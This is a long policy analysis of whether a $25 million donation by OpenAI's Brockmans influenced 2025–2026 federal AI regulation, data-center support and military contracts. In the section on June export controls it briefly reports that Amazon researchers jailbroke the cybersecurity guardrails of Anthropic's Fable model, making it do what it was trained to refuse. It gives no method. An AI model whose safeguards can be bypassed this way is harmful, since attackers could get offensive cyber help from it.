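Brewster would presumably reply that the rule remained under consideration until December 2025, so a donation could still have decided the outcome. The regulatory agenda, a periodic list of the rules that federal agencies are working on, isn't strong enough evidence for that. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* explains that the agenda's "completed" category covers rules that agencies have either finished or withdrawn since the last edition. A "completed" entry records when an agency closed a file, which may be long after anyone stopped working on it. The agenda also has a separate category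 for items on which agencies expect to do nothing for a year. Better evidence would be a record of Commerce officials preparing a final version in the summer of 2025 and dropping it after September 12. Brewster's timeline, as Raw Story presents it, contains no such evidence.

The Lever also makes the rule sound stronger than it was. It quotes officials as saying that the rule was needed to prevent "dangerous accidents" that could injure or kill people. In the proposal, those words come from a passage about the difficulty of relying on AI in defense work, where the margin for error is small. Under the rule, officials would have learned more about such failures but gained no power to prevent them. BIS never adopted the rule, so no company had ever been required to comply with it.

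The site has better support for its other charge, that the AI companies pressed for lighter rules and later claimed to have always welcomed federal regulation. OpenAI did move from accepting compulsory reports to proposing voluntary ones. But this charge is about lobbying, and it would still apply if the Brockmans had given nothing. The withdrawal also helped every developer above the threshold, including Anthropic. At most, the gift could plausibly have removed a small chance that the administration would change its mind on this issue.

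### The order Trump pulled in May 2026

A new model led the administration to change its mind, at least in part. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic developed Mythos, which was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the company, worried, limited access to selected technology companies and financial institutions under an arrangement it called Project Glasswing. Tech Brew (2026) reported in early May that the White House was considering formal government testing of AI models before their release, possibly led by the Pentagon, and that much of the plan resembled the Biden-era rules Trump had undone.

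Officials disagreed about how far the rules should go. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, answered on social media that the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the danger seriously and led much of the response to Mythos. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests.

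The compromise was an executive order built around voluntary review. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft. A developer could ask the government whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model." If it did, the developer could give the government and certain "trusted partners" up to 90 days of early access, so that they could find and repair vulnerabilities before the public release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic espionage and defense, would lead the classified tests that set the threshold for covered models. The rest of the draft mostly dealt with the government's own cybersecurity, and one clause stated that the order created no mandatory licensing or permit system.

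Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, found one mandatory provision, which required the attorney general to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. The provision placed no duty on the developers.

OpenAI supported this order. Anthropic also supported it, according to Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. The draft was close to the federal half of the bargain that Lehane proposed fourteen months earlier, but it offered no relief from state law or liability.

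The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it on May 21. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and David Sacks each spoke to the president that morning or the night before. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump said that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

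Sacks had stepped down as AI adviser in March but still co-chaired the president's council of advisers on science and technology. Earlier that week he had reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose the order. According to Kahn, he then told Trump that voluntary vetting could become a licensing system in practice, and that a future president might make it compulsory. These concerns have some merit. A company that skipped a government security review would have to explain why to its customers, and Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favored the order, conceded that voluntary programs can become templates for mandatory ones. They also accepted that a 90-day wait is a significant burden in a fast-moving industry.

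It is less certain how much the calls mattered. TechRound reported that Musk and Meta both denied being the deciding factor. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) attributed the delay mainly to Trump's own view, quoting a source who said that he "just hates regulation." If so, the callers were encouraging him to do what he already wanted.

Either way, OpenAI's support did not save the order. The Brockmans had given MAGA Inc. five times what Musk gave it in June 2025, yet the president sided with Musk over a measure their company backed. Musk's spending in the 2024 election was far larger than both gifts, and Sacks had spent more than a year working for Trump. Still, the events of May 21 are evidence against the view that $25 million bought a decisive voice on AI policy. OpenAI may not have lost much, because it could do everything the order asked of it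 without an order. It isn't publicly known whether Brockman or Altman tried to call the president back.

### The June order and the controls on Anthropic

On June 2, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, the White House released a version of the order. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for government review of some advanced models, the same basic design that OpenAI had supported in May. By mid-June, the leading developers were working out how to comply. *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, criticized the new framework and named Anthropic and OpenAI.

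In mid-June, soon after the voluntary framework began, the government used a much harsher power and imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a related Anthropic model meant for general release. *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, which had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, had found a way to "jailbreak" some of Fable's cybersecurity guardrails, getting the model to do things Anthropic had trained it to refuse. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called the White House about the jailbreak.

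American export control law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic therefore could not let its own foreign employees use the two models, and it could not quickly separate its American customers from everyone else. It switched both models off for all users and sent executives to Washington to negotiate.

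The decision surprised people who had just read the June order because it relied on export law. The order disclaimed any licensing power but did not cancel the licensing powers that other laws already grant, so the government could keep its review system voluntary and still forbid the distribution of a model. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Kahn's colleague Beatrice Nolan that this amounted to a "backdoor licensing regime." Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, complained that the requirements changed constantly and were secret "even to the administration itself."

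Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser under Biden, made a related complaint in The Next Web (2026). He said officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they had hired no experts and made no preparations, and that the result was "opaque, almost vibes-based." He considered it far more damaging to the companies than anything Biden had planned. Khan's work for Biden gives him an obvious interest in that comparison, but the history of the reporting rule gives it some support. Under the rule, BIS would have collected developers' own test results on software vulnerabilities every quarter, and Bullock had argued in 2024 that this work would teach the bureau how to interpret them. Without it, a phone call from the chief executive of Amazon, a rival that sells its own AI models as well as Anthropic's, had a great deal of influence. Avoiding a few hundred hours of paperwork may have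 done the industry more harm than good.

The officials who wanted more control had a serious case. Görgen reports that Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, regarded Mythos as a national security emergency. The White House had already refused to let Anthropic admit more companies to Project Glasswing, saying that wider access was itself a risk. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to see advanced models early. Support for testing was also broader than the phone calls in May suggested. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had asked the president to make testing compulsory. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

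One argument for secrecy is that publishing exactly which attacks a model can carry out would help attackers. That is a better reason for classifying the tests than for leaving the criteria unpublished. A company can't prepare for a standard it has never seen, and Görgen points out that intelligence agencies' work isn't subject to the public comment, open records and court challenges that constrain a civilian regulator.

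Many security specialists thought the government had misjudged the danger in this case. They told Kahn that the Fable jailbreak unlocked no offensive ability that was missing from other available models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. More than 100 experts signed a letter arguing that Fable and Mythos helped people defending computer systems more than attackers. What Jassy told the White House remained private, so officials may have known of something worse.

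Anthropic stayed in business despite the controls. By November a later version, Claude Fable 5.2, ranked first in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

### OpenAI's treatment beside Anthropic's

The government did not restrict GPT-5.5, although tests by OpenAI and by the UK government's AI Security Institute had found it almost as capable as Mythos. OpenAI was offering the model through a "trusted access" program that was less restrictive than Glasswing, yet officials had not given its growth the same scrutiny, as Kahn noted in May. Three weeks later they imposed export controls on Anthropic's models but not on OpenAI's. Capability alone does not explain this difference in treatment, which is the most suggestive fact in the episode for anyone asking whether Brockman's donation helped OpenAI.

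Favor toward a donor's company is one explanation, but several others fit at least as well. Anthropic had announced Mythos as a dangerous model, while OpenAI attracted less attention for a similar one. Amazon reported a flaw in Fable specifically. Anthropic was also in open conflict with the administration over military uses of its models and was funding a campaign for AI regulation. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). Ball also expected harsher enforcement against organizations the administration disliked.

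If Thierer and Ball are right, Anthropic's punishment is the exception that needs explaining. OpenAI's escape needs no special cause, because Google, Microsoft and Meta escaped too. A $25 million donation might help a company avoid being treated as an enemy, but so would staying out of a public fight with the Pentagon. To separate the two effects, it would help to have a company that had quarreled with the administration and donated heavily, or one that had done neither and was punished anyway. Musk comes closest to the first case, having fallen out with Trump in public in 2025, but his history with the president is too unusual to generalize from.

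Anthropic had access to the White House but still lost two products in an afternoon. Wiles had met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the weeks before the May order, and the company's spending on federal lobbying rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Görgen.

OpenAI's easier treatment didn't last long. Later in June, the government managed the launch of the company's own new model. By then Khan was describing "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" across the industry. OpenAI was still better off than Anthropic, since a supervised launch is better than a forced shutdown. But if the Brockmans' money had secured an exemption from federal control over frontier models, OpenAI could probably have launched this model without supervision.

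Still, this system makes political goodwill more valuable because officials decide on releases case by case. If a statute set the conditions, a company could meet them by doing engineering work and filing documents. Axios found companies "navigating personalities and broader politics as much as policy." An adviser to several large developers told The Next Web that they seemed to be "walking on eggshells," because lobbying too hard might provoke export controls or other retaliation. An executive in that position might well be glad to have given money to the president's super PAC, whether or not anyone in the government mentioned it.

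That can't have been Brockman's reason for giving in September 2025, at least not in this form, because Mythos did not yet exist and the administration was then dismissing the fears that later led it to act. The discretionary system of 2026 raised the potential value of a gift he had already made.

### The White House Accord

Trump's public position remained unsettled after June. CBS News reported in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) that he rejected new calls for AI guardrails in mid-September 2026, writing that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT." Basu wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026) that agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year.

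Two weeks later, on September 29, the president and the AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments are voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, not only machines that surpass human beings, and an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to adopt the term without changing the legal definition of AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

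On December 3, Trump's AI task force set deadlines for the federal rules on the most capable AI models. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place.

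The accord includes outside audits, which BIS never proposed in the abandoned Commerce rule, but it is much weaker on enforcement, because BIS could have imposed penalties under its rule. Like the May draft, the accord gave OpenAI the voluntary arrangement it had wanted, but not the protection from state law. Anthropic, whose best models had been switched off for part of June, agreed to the same deadlines.

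## Data centers: permits, power, tax credits and loan guarantees

OpenAI wanted federal help with permits, electricity and financing for its data centers, although it mostly wanted the government to leave it alone on state laws and model testing. Far more money is at stake with data centers, and the president's appointees can decide much of this without Congress. By early December 2026, the administration had moved to speed up permits and had offered federal land and power for a huge Ohio site that OpenAI will rent. Congress had not given data centers the tax credit OpenAI requested, and there was no public sign of a federal guarantee for the company's debts. OpenAI had promised to pay for the power supply its data centers need.

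### Stargate and the president's offer

OpenAI formed the Stargate venture with the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the software company Oracle to build AI data centers. Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, said the partners would start deploying $100 billion immediately and aim for $500 billion within four years, according to the transcript of Trump's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025).

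Nover's *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* described Stargate as a joint venture funded with private rather than federal money. Its backers also included MGX, an investor based in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI is usually a tenant in such projects and has rented its computing infrastructure from companies such as Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. A subsidy for a building's owner would therefore usually not go directly to OpenAI.

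At the launch, Trump offered the companies help with electricity but no subsidy. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before, and he promised to "help a lot through emergency declarations" and to make it easy for the companies to generate power at their own sites.

Son said the companies would not have decided to go ahead with the project if Trump had lost the election, and Altman told the president that "we wouldn't be able to do this without you." But Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said at the same event that ten buildings were already under construction in Abilene, Texas, so work on the first site had started before Trump could do anything for it. These statements of gratitude are poor evidence of how much the project depended on him, but they show that OpenAI was on good terms with the White House almost eight months before the Brockmans' gift.

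By late October 2025, Lehane counted six American sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and Wisconsin. Together they had nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion in planned investment over three years. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### What Washington controls

A private data center on private land may need little directly from the federal government. The government becomes important when the project uses something federal, or when a shortage of power or equipment delays it.

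The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, such as leasing land or issuing certain permits. A "categorical exclusion" lets an agency skip most of this work for types of action that normally have no significant effect. NEPA does not apply to projects that involve no major federal decision, so relief from it most helps developers who want federal land or money.

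The government also has a lot of land to offer. Some of it is at Cold War nuclear sites, where the Trump administration has been promoting data center campuses powered by natural gas.

The federal government's authority over the electric grid is more limited. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, while states oversee the retail service that most customers buy. In October 2025, the Energy Department urged FERC to claim jurisdiction over how very large electricity users connect to the grid and write standard rules for them. Lehane welcomed this in his letter to the White House a week later.

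Tariffs affect the price of imported transformers, servers and metals, and the president can set many of them under existing law. It is a little surprising that Lehane did not ask for tariff relief in that letter. He complained that critical equipment often took more than two years to arrive and that a few foreign suppliers dominated the necessary materials, but he proposed subsidizing American manufacturers instead, which was probably easier to ask of a president who likes tariffs.

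State and local authorities decide much of the rest. Perkins Coie (2026) described state and regional bodies acting on their own to manage the growth of data centers. In March 2026, Texas regulators proposed lower connection fees for large users and minimum readiness standards to determine which projects the grid operator would study first. Local boards control zoning, and an executive order can't force them to rezone land. Some boards oppose data centers. Just Security noted after Stargate's launch that communities had already resisted data centers over their use of water and electricity.

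### The July 2025 permitting order

Trump signed an order on data center permits on July 23, 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out. The order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), covers AI facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. A project qualifies for help if it meets that threshold, its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. OpenAI's six sites averaged more than a gigawatt, over ten times the power threshold.

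The order mainly directs agencies to prepare faster permitting procedures. They had ten days to identify existing categorical exclusions that could help these projects, and the White House's environmental council was to coordinate new ones. The Environmental Protection Agency was to revise rules under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and other statutes, and to find contaminated sites that developers could reuse. The Army was to consider a single nationwide permit for data center work in streams and wetlands. For endangered species, agencies were to review ten years of common construction activities together instead of consulting separately on each project.

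Trump also told the Commerce Department to start a financial support initiative, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and commitments to buy a project's output. Agencies were to presume that such aid did not trigger environmental review under NEPA if it covered less than half of a project's cost. The government could therefore provide almost $5 billion for a $10 billion site without that aid requiring a review.

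The order gives officials a good deal of choice over the use of federal land. The Interior and Energy departments are to offer suitable sites after consulting the Commerce Department about which companies should receive them. The order requires the Defense Department, but not the other two, to lease its land competitively. A company that wanted an Energy Department site had reason to stay on good terms with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

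The order's last section limits its provisions to what existing law allows and to money that Congress has approved. The order does not change state permits, utility rates or zoning. It also does not single out OpenAI, and Google, Meta and any other large developer could qualify on the same terms. Brockman's donation came after the order and so cannot explain it, but officials still had to decide how to use the discretion the order gave them.

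### OpenAI's October letter

Lehane's second letter to OSTP, sent six weeks after the Brockmans donated to MAGA Inc., described an "electron gap" with China. He wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. He proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, nearly double what the United States added in 2024.

Most of the letter is about how to reach the target. Lehane wanted agencies to use existing federal loan programs for transmission lines. He asked for shorter deadlines for water and air permits, new categorical exclusions, and a standard permitting process for data centers with advanced cooling systems. He also wanted FERC to connect large users more quickly if they agreed to cut their consumption when the grid was under strain. OpenAI said it designed its own data centers to do this. The July order had already started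 some of these measures.

Latitude Media, which covers the energy industry, pointed out that renewables, along with some gas, would inevitably dominate a buildout fast enough to meet the 100-gigawatt goal, because solar farms and batteries are among the quickest things to add and gas turbines have a growing backlog. The Trump administration was hostile to renewable subsidies. In a later fact sheet on electricity costs, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the White House boasted of having ended them. OpenAI and the administration agreed that the country needed more power, but Lehane's target probably required more of the renewable power that Trump disliked.

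Lehane also proposed a strategic reserve of copper, aluminum, processed rare earths and raw semiconductor materials, modeled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil. The government would be a dependable customer for American producers and could release the stock during a shortage. The administration was already working on a $1 billion reserve of critical minerals, so Lehane was asking it to extend an existing policy.

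He requested different financial support for data centers and their suppliers, a distinction that became important a few days later. He suggested grants, cost-sharing, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of grid equipment and raw materials, and asked that AI data centers be eligible for the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit.

### What the tax credit could be worth

The credit, Section 48D of the tax code, returns 35% of a company's qualified investment in factories that make chips or chipmaking equipment. If Congress extended it to data centers, a company that built one for $10 billion, with every cost eligible, would receive a credit of $3.5 billion, or 140 times the Brockmans' gift.

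The assumption about eligible costs is generous. Investment credits generally exclude land, and Congress could also exclude chips, which make up much of the expense. But $10 billion is small for this industry. Stargate's original target was $500 billion, and 35% of that is $175 billion.

The credit is also refundable, according to Read in *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill*, so the Treasury pays it in cash to a company that owes too little income tax to use it. That makes it much more useful than an ordinary credit to a company with heavy losses, such as OpenAI at the time.

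But OpenAI might not receive it. An investment credit normally goes to the property's owner, and OpenAI rents. At a Stargate site, the payment could go to Oracle or a SoftBank subsidiary, and OpenAI would benefit only to the extent that its landlord charged lower rent. With many companies competing for scarce data centers, a landlord might keep much of the money.

OpenAI's rivals would also benefit from the credit. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon own large data centers, and xAI builds its own. Technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure was on course to pass $700 billion in 2026, according to a Reuters article in The Straits Times, *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026). If all of that qualified, the credit would cost the government $245 billion for a single year's investment. Much of it wouldn't qualify, since some of the building is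 abroad, but the figure gives a sense of the potential scale. In *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025), SiliconANGLE expected OpenAI to be among the largest beneficiaries, which seems right if one includes benefits it receives through its partners.

The value of the credit explains why a company would lobby hard for it, but does not show that the gift was part of that effort. The figure of 140 is easy to misuse because the same reasoning makes almost any donation by anyone in the industry look like a bargain, whether or not it has any effect. Someone who owned the whole $10 billion site would break even on a $25 million gift if it raised the chance of getting the credit by about 0.7 percentage points. The Brockmans did not own the site, and the decision was up to Congress, not the president whose super PAC they funded.

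### The "backstop" episode

A federal backstop is a government promise to cover a company's debt if the company can't pay. It costs the government nothing at first, and lenders charge less interest when the Treasury bears the risk. On $10 billion of debt, a rate one percentage point lower saves the borrower $100 million a year.

In the first week of November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" for AI data centers. OpenAI was losing money while committing to enormous spending, and many people took her remark as a request for taxpayers to insure that spending. Friar soon took the remark back, saying that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point." On November 6, Altman wrote on X that the company was not looking for a bailout.

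Sacks then publicly ruled out a federal bailout for AI. SiliconANGLE reported on November 7 that White House officials had also indicated that they were not considering a backstop for AI infrastructure loans. The same day, Bloomberg reported Lehane's request for the tax credit in *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025), which Bloomberg Law carried. The timing was awkward for OpenAI because it had spent the previous two days explaining that it didn't want a government rescue.

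Altman's denial is compatible with the October letter, but only on a careful reading. A bailout rescues a company that has already failed, whereas a loan guarantee is promised beforehand and a tax credit pays companies whether they succeed or fail. Lehane had asked for a tax credit for data centers and loan guarantees for manufacturers, so OpenAI could truthfully say that the letter did not ask the government to guarantee its own data centers. Friar's retreat is harder to reconcile with the company's March submission, in which OpenAI had backed government guarantees as a way to finance AI infrastructure.

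Sacks's refusal was also narrower than it sounded, because it left in place the July order telling the Commerce Department to set up financial support that could include loan guarantees. The administration could still provide something similar to what Sacks had refused, under a less unpopular name.

Even so, the president's AI adviser publicly ruled out a rescue, a matter of great value to OpenAI, less than eight weeks after the Brockmans' donation. That would be surprising if the donation had bought a promise of financial protection. He may not have known about the donation, though, because MAGA Inc. had not yet disclosed it.

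#### Warren's letter

Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was not reassured. On November 18 she wrote to Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, citing reports that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of the year, more than three times its revenue (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She suspected that OpenAI was deliberately trying to entangle itself so thoroughly with the government and the wider economy that Washington would have to save it.

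Warren's five questions were about:

- what assistance the administration planned to give OpenAI or other AI companies;
- whether the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit should be available to them;
- whether the government should support them through the Defense Production Act, the law that lets it finance industries needed for national defense;
- whether any White House official had discussed a backstop with an AI company, and if so, when and with whom;
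- whether anyone had prepared a plan for an "explicit or implicit backstop."

She asked for answers by December 1. As a member of the minority party, she had no power to compel them.

Warren overstated her case when she wrote that OpenAI wanted guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its data center investments. In his October letter, Lehane mentions that law in connection with manufacturers and the raw-materials reserve. Such aid would make transformers and metals easier for OpenAI to get, but it wouldn't cover the company's losses.

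Her question about an implicit backstop was better, because investors may lend at lower rates to a company they expect the government to rescue, even if every official denies that it would. Sacks's statement could not settle this question, since a later administration, or the same one in a financial panic, might decide differently.

Warren also complained about the administration's ties to AI donors, citing the money companies and executives were giving for Trump's new White House ballroom. She did not mention the Brockmans' gift, which was not yet public.

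### What Congress did with the requests

By July 2026 the tax credit still covered only factories for chips and chipmaking equipment, and companies had to start construction by December 31, 2026 to qualify. SEMI, the semiconductor industry's trade association, sent executives to Congress in July to ask for an extension of several years. It also wanted the credit to cover materials, specialty chemicals and gases, and chip design. The materials overlapped with Lehane's request for the chip supply chain, but SEMI did not propose adding data centers, which would have made an extension far more expensive.

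*CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (Michel, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute on November 12, argued that the credit already subsidizes data centers and urged Congress to let it expire on schedule. Cheaper chip factories may lower the cost of equipping data centers, but this is a much less direct subsidy than paying 35% of the cost of the building.

OpenAI had also endorsed the SPEED Act, a bipartisan proposal to reduce NEPA delays. In October, WilmerHale wrote in *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026) that agreements on permits and taxes were possible after the midterm elections but might slip into 2027. Congress still had not finished permitting reform on November 30, with less than three weeks of the session left, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026).

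A year after Lehane's letter, OpenAI had gotten neither of the main things it needed from Congress. It had done better where the administration could act alone. In July 2026, for example, the Energy Department completed a $3.26 billion loan for about 100 transmission projects in Texas (Patteson, 2026, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*). Lehane had asked for federal loans for power lines, and OpenAI's flagship campus is in Texas. But the projects improve the public grid for every data center and household the lines serve, so the loan is weak evidence of a favor to one donor.

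### Anger over electricity bills

Trump had promised in his campaign to lower electricity costs. He had not yet done so when he brought technology companies to the White House to discuss power on March 4, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech firms sign Trump pledge to have data centers pay* (2026). Data centers were an obvious target for voters' anger. If a utility builds power plants and lines for a data center and spreads the cost over all its customers, households help pay even if they never use AI.

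The administration had begun changing its approach that January, when it intervened in PJM, the electricity market that covers Ohio and much of the mid-Atlantic. It said it wanted companies that build data centers to pay for the associated power, even if they didn't use it. At the March event, OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their data centers, pay for all the grid upgrades the centers required, and offer backup power in emergencies. Sacks said in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) that new data centers would not raise electricity prices for residential customers.

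At Stargate's launch, Trump offered to let the companies build their own power plants to bypass the slow grid. Fourteen months later, he presented building them as the companies' obligation to the public. The policy still favored rapid construction, but the companies now had to accept the cost, or at least say they did.

States and utilities still have to turn the pledge into actual electricity rates. Colman, Miller and Long (2026), in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge*, reported that energy market experts did not believe the pledge would protect ordinary customers. Their doubt is reasonable because a data center with its own gas plant still competes with utilities for turbines, fuel and workers, which can raise everyone's costs.

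Under the pledge, OpenAI would pay for new power, which is expensive but gives the company an answer to hostile neighbors and legislators. The pledge evidently hadn't ended their opposition by November 2026, when OpenAI was considering renaming data centers "compute campuses" to win people over, according to *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* (Hale, 2026). The Brockmans' gift did not exempt the company from the president's new position, and OpenAI signed the same terms as Google and Meta.

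### The Ohio site

OpenAI received its most valuable federal help in Pike County, Ohio, where the government once enriched uranium. On August 17, 2026, the company announced that it would lease about eight gigawatts of computing capacity there, more than it had planned for its six earlier sites combined. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build, own and operate the data center under a 20-year lease, according to OpenAI (2026). The site includes private land and land controlled by the Energy Department.

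Electricity is the scarcest of the benefits on offer. Converge Digest reported that SB Energy plans about 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation at the site, along with a proposed $4.2 billion investment in transmission lines with the utility AEP Ohio. US officials say Japan is funding the gas plant under its 2025 trade deal with the United States. The whole project, including chips, could cost more than $500 billion.

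#### A guarantee from Nvidia

The project's lenders wanted a financially stronger company than OpenAI to back the lease. Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in conditional lease and power payments, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). It also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Nvidia has a commercial reason to take the risk because the site will use only its chips.

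This is very close to what Friar described in November 2025, except that Nvidia's shareholders, rather than taxpayers, bear the risk of missed payments. It also suggests that OpenAI had no secret federal guarantee, since with one it would have had less need to ask its chip supplier for help.

The arrangement does not resolve Warren's concern. Axios noted that it could revive fears of a "circular" AI bubble, in which suppliers, customers and investors depend on one another, so a single failure could spread. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the description and said that OpenAI would pay the lease. If OpenAI couldn't, the loss would fall on Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, and the government might find it harder not to intervene.

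#### Who gets the power

In July, three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, The Wall Street Journal reported that the US government controlled the site's power and that Lutnick was involved in deciding which company got access to it. The Journal said OpenAI was among the most interested companies, but Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to him in the preceding weeks. Reuters, which relayed the report, could not immediately verify it.

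Raw Story's *Trump alarms red state with power plant bombshell* (2026), citing Heatmap News, reported that administration officials were racing to finish the environmental review of the project's power plant, which would be the largest fossil-fuel plant ever built in the country. In October 2025, Lehane had asked for faster reviews on federal land. Steffen's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* (2026) reported that Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, was in Cincinnati promoting the investment two months after OpenAI announced its lease.

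All the conditions for influence were present in this decision. The president's appointees made it after the gift, several companies were interested, and OpenAI ended up with most of the capacity. Of everything in OpenAI's data center program, this comes closest to benefiting one company alone.

There is a good commercial explanation, however. The developer belongs to SoftBank, OpenAI's partner in Stargate since the beginning, and OpenAI had already spent several weeks in advanced talks to lease the site when the Journal reported on it. OpenAI was willing to take eight gigawatts and brought Nvidia's guarantee. The administration was also offering old nuclear sites to other developers. In July, NextEra Energy and Brookfield announced plans for one in Paducah, Kentucky. Determining whether the Brockmans' money had any influence in Ohio would require knowing what the other companies offered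 and how Lutnick compared them, and that information is not public.

Federal support for the Pike County campus also has limits. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, reported that the first buildings might go on private land because the old uranium plant is still undergoing a long cleanup. SB Energy had options to buy just over 1,000 acres nearby and had applied to Ohio's environmental agency for permission to fill streams and wetlands. The first 800 megawatts, due in 2028, will come mainly from the existing grid. OpenAI says SB Energy will pay for the grid upgrades and new transmission lines, and that OpenAI will start paying rent only as capacity becomes available.

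## Government and military contracts

OpenAI already had federal customers when the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc. in September 2025. Three months earlier, the Defense Department had signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, and in August civilian agencies gained access to ChatGPT for $1 each. On February 27, 2026, the Pentagon agreed to put OpenAI's models on its classified networks, hours after Trump had ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's. Critics later connected this deal with the gift. The available contract records show small sums and no special treatment, but they don't establish what happened on February 27.

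### Contracts before the gift

On June 16, 2025, the Defense Department hired OpenAI to build prototype AI systems for combat and office work. The agreement was worth up to $200 million, but the department committed just under $2 million at signing. The maximum equaled 2% of the $10 billion a year that OpenAI said it was earning, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025).

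The work was due to finish in July 2026. Breaking Defense contrasted this short schedule with Pentagon technology contracts that have huge headline values but guarantee only a fraction of them. OpenAI's agreement has turned out to be similar. According to the procurement database HigherGov, the department had committed $1,999,999 as of March 31, 2026, nine months after signing, which was 1% of the headline value and one dollar more than at signing. The end date had moved to June 2027.

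Within weeks of OpenAI's award, the same Pentagon office gave similar $200 million agreements to xAI, Google and Anthropic (Breaking Defense, *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil*, 2026).

Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in some ways. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The order also records that Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in June 2025, received the highest cloud-security certifications for unclassified work. Lehane had complained to the White House that March about how long such approvals took. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic was also the first AI lab on the Pentagon's classified networks, through a partnership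 with the software company Palantir.

### ChatGPT for a dollar

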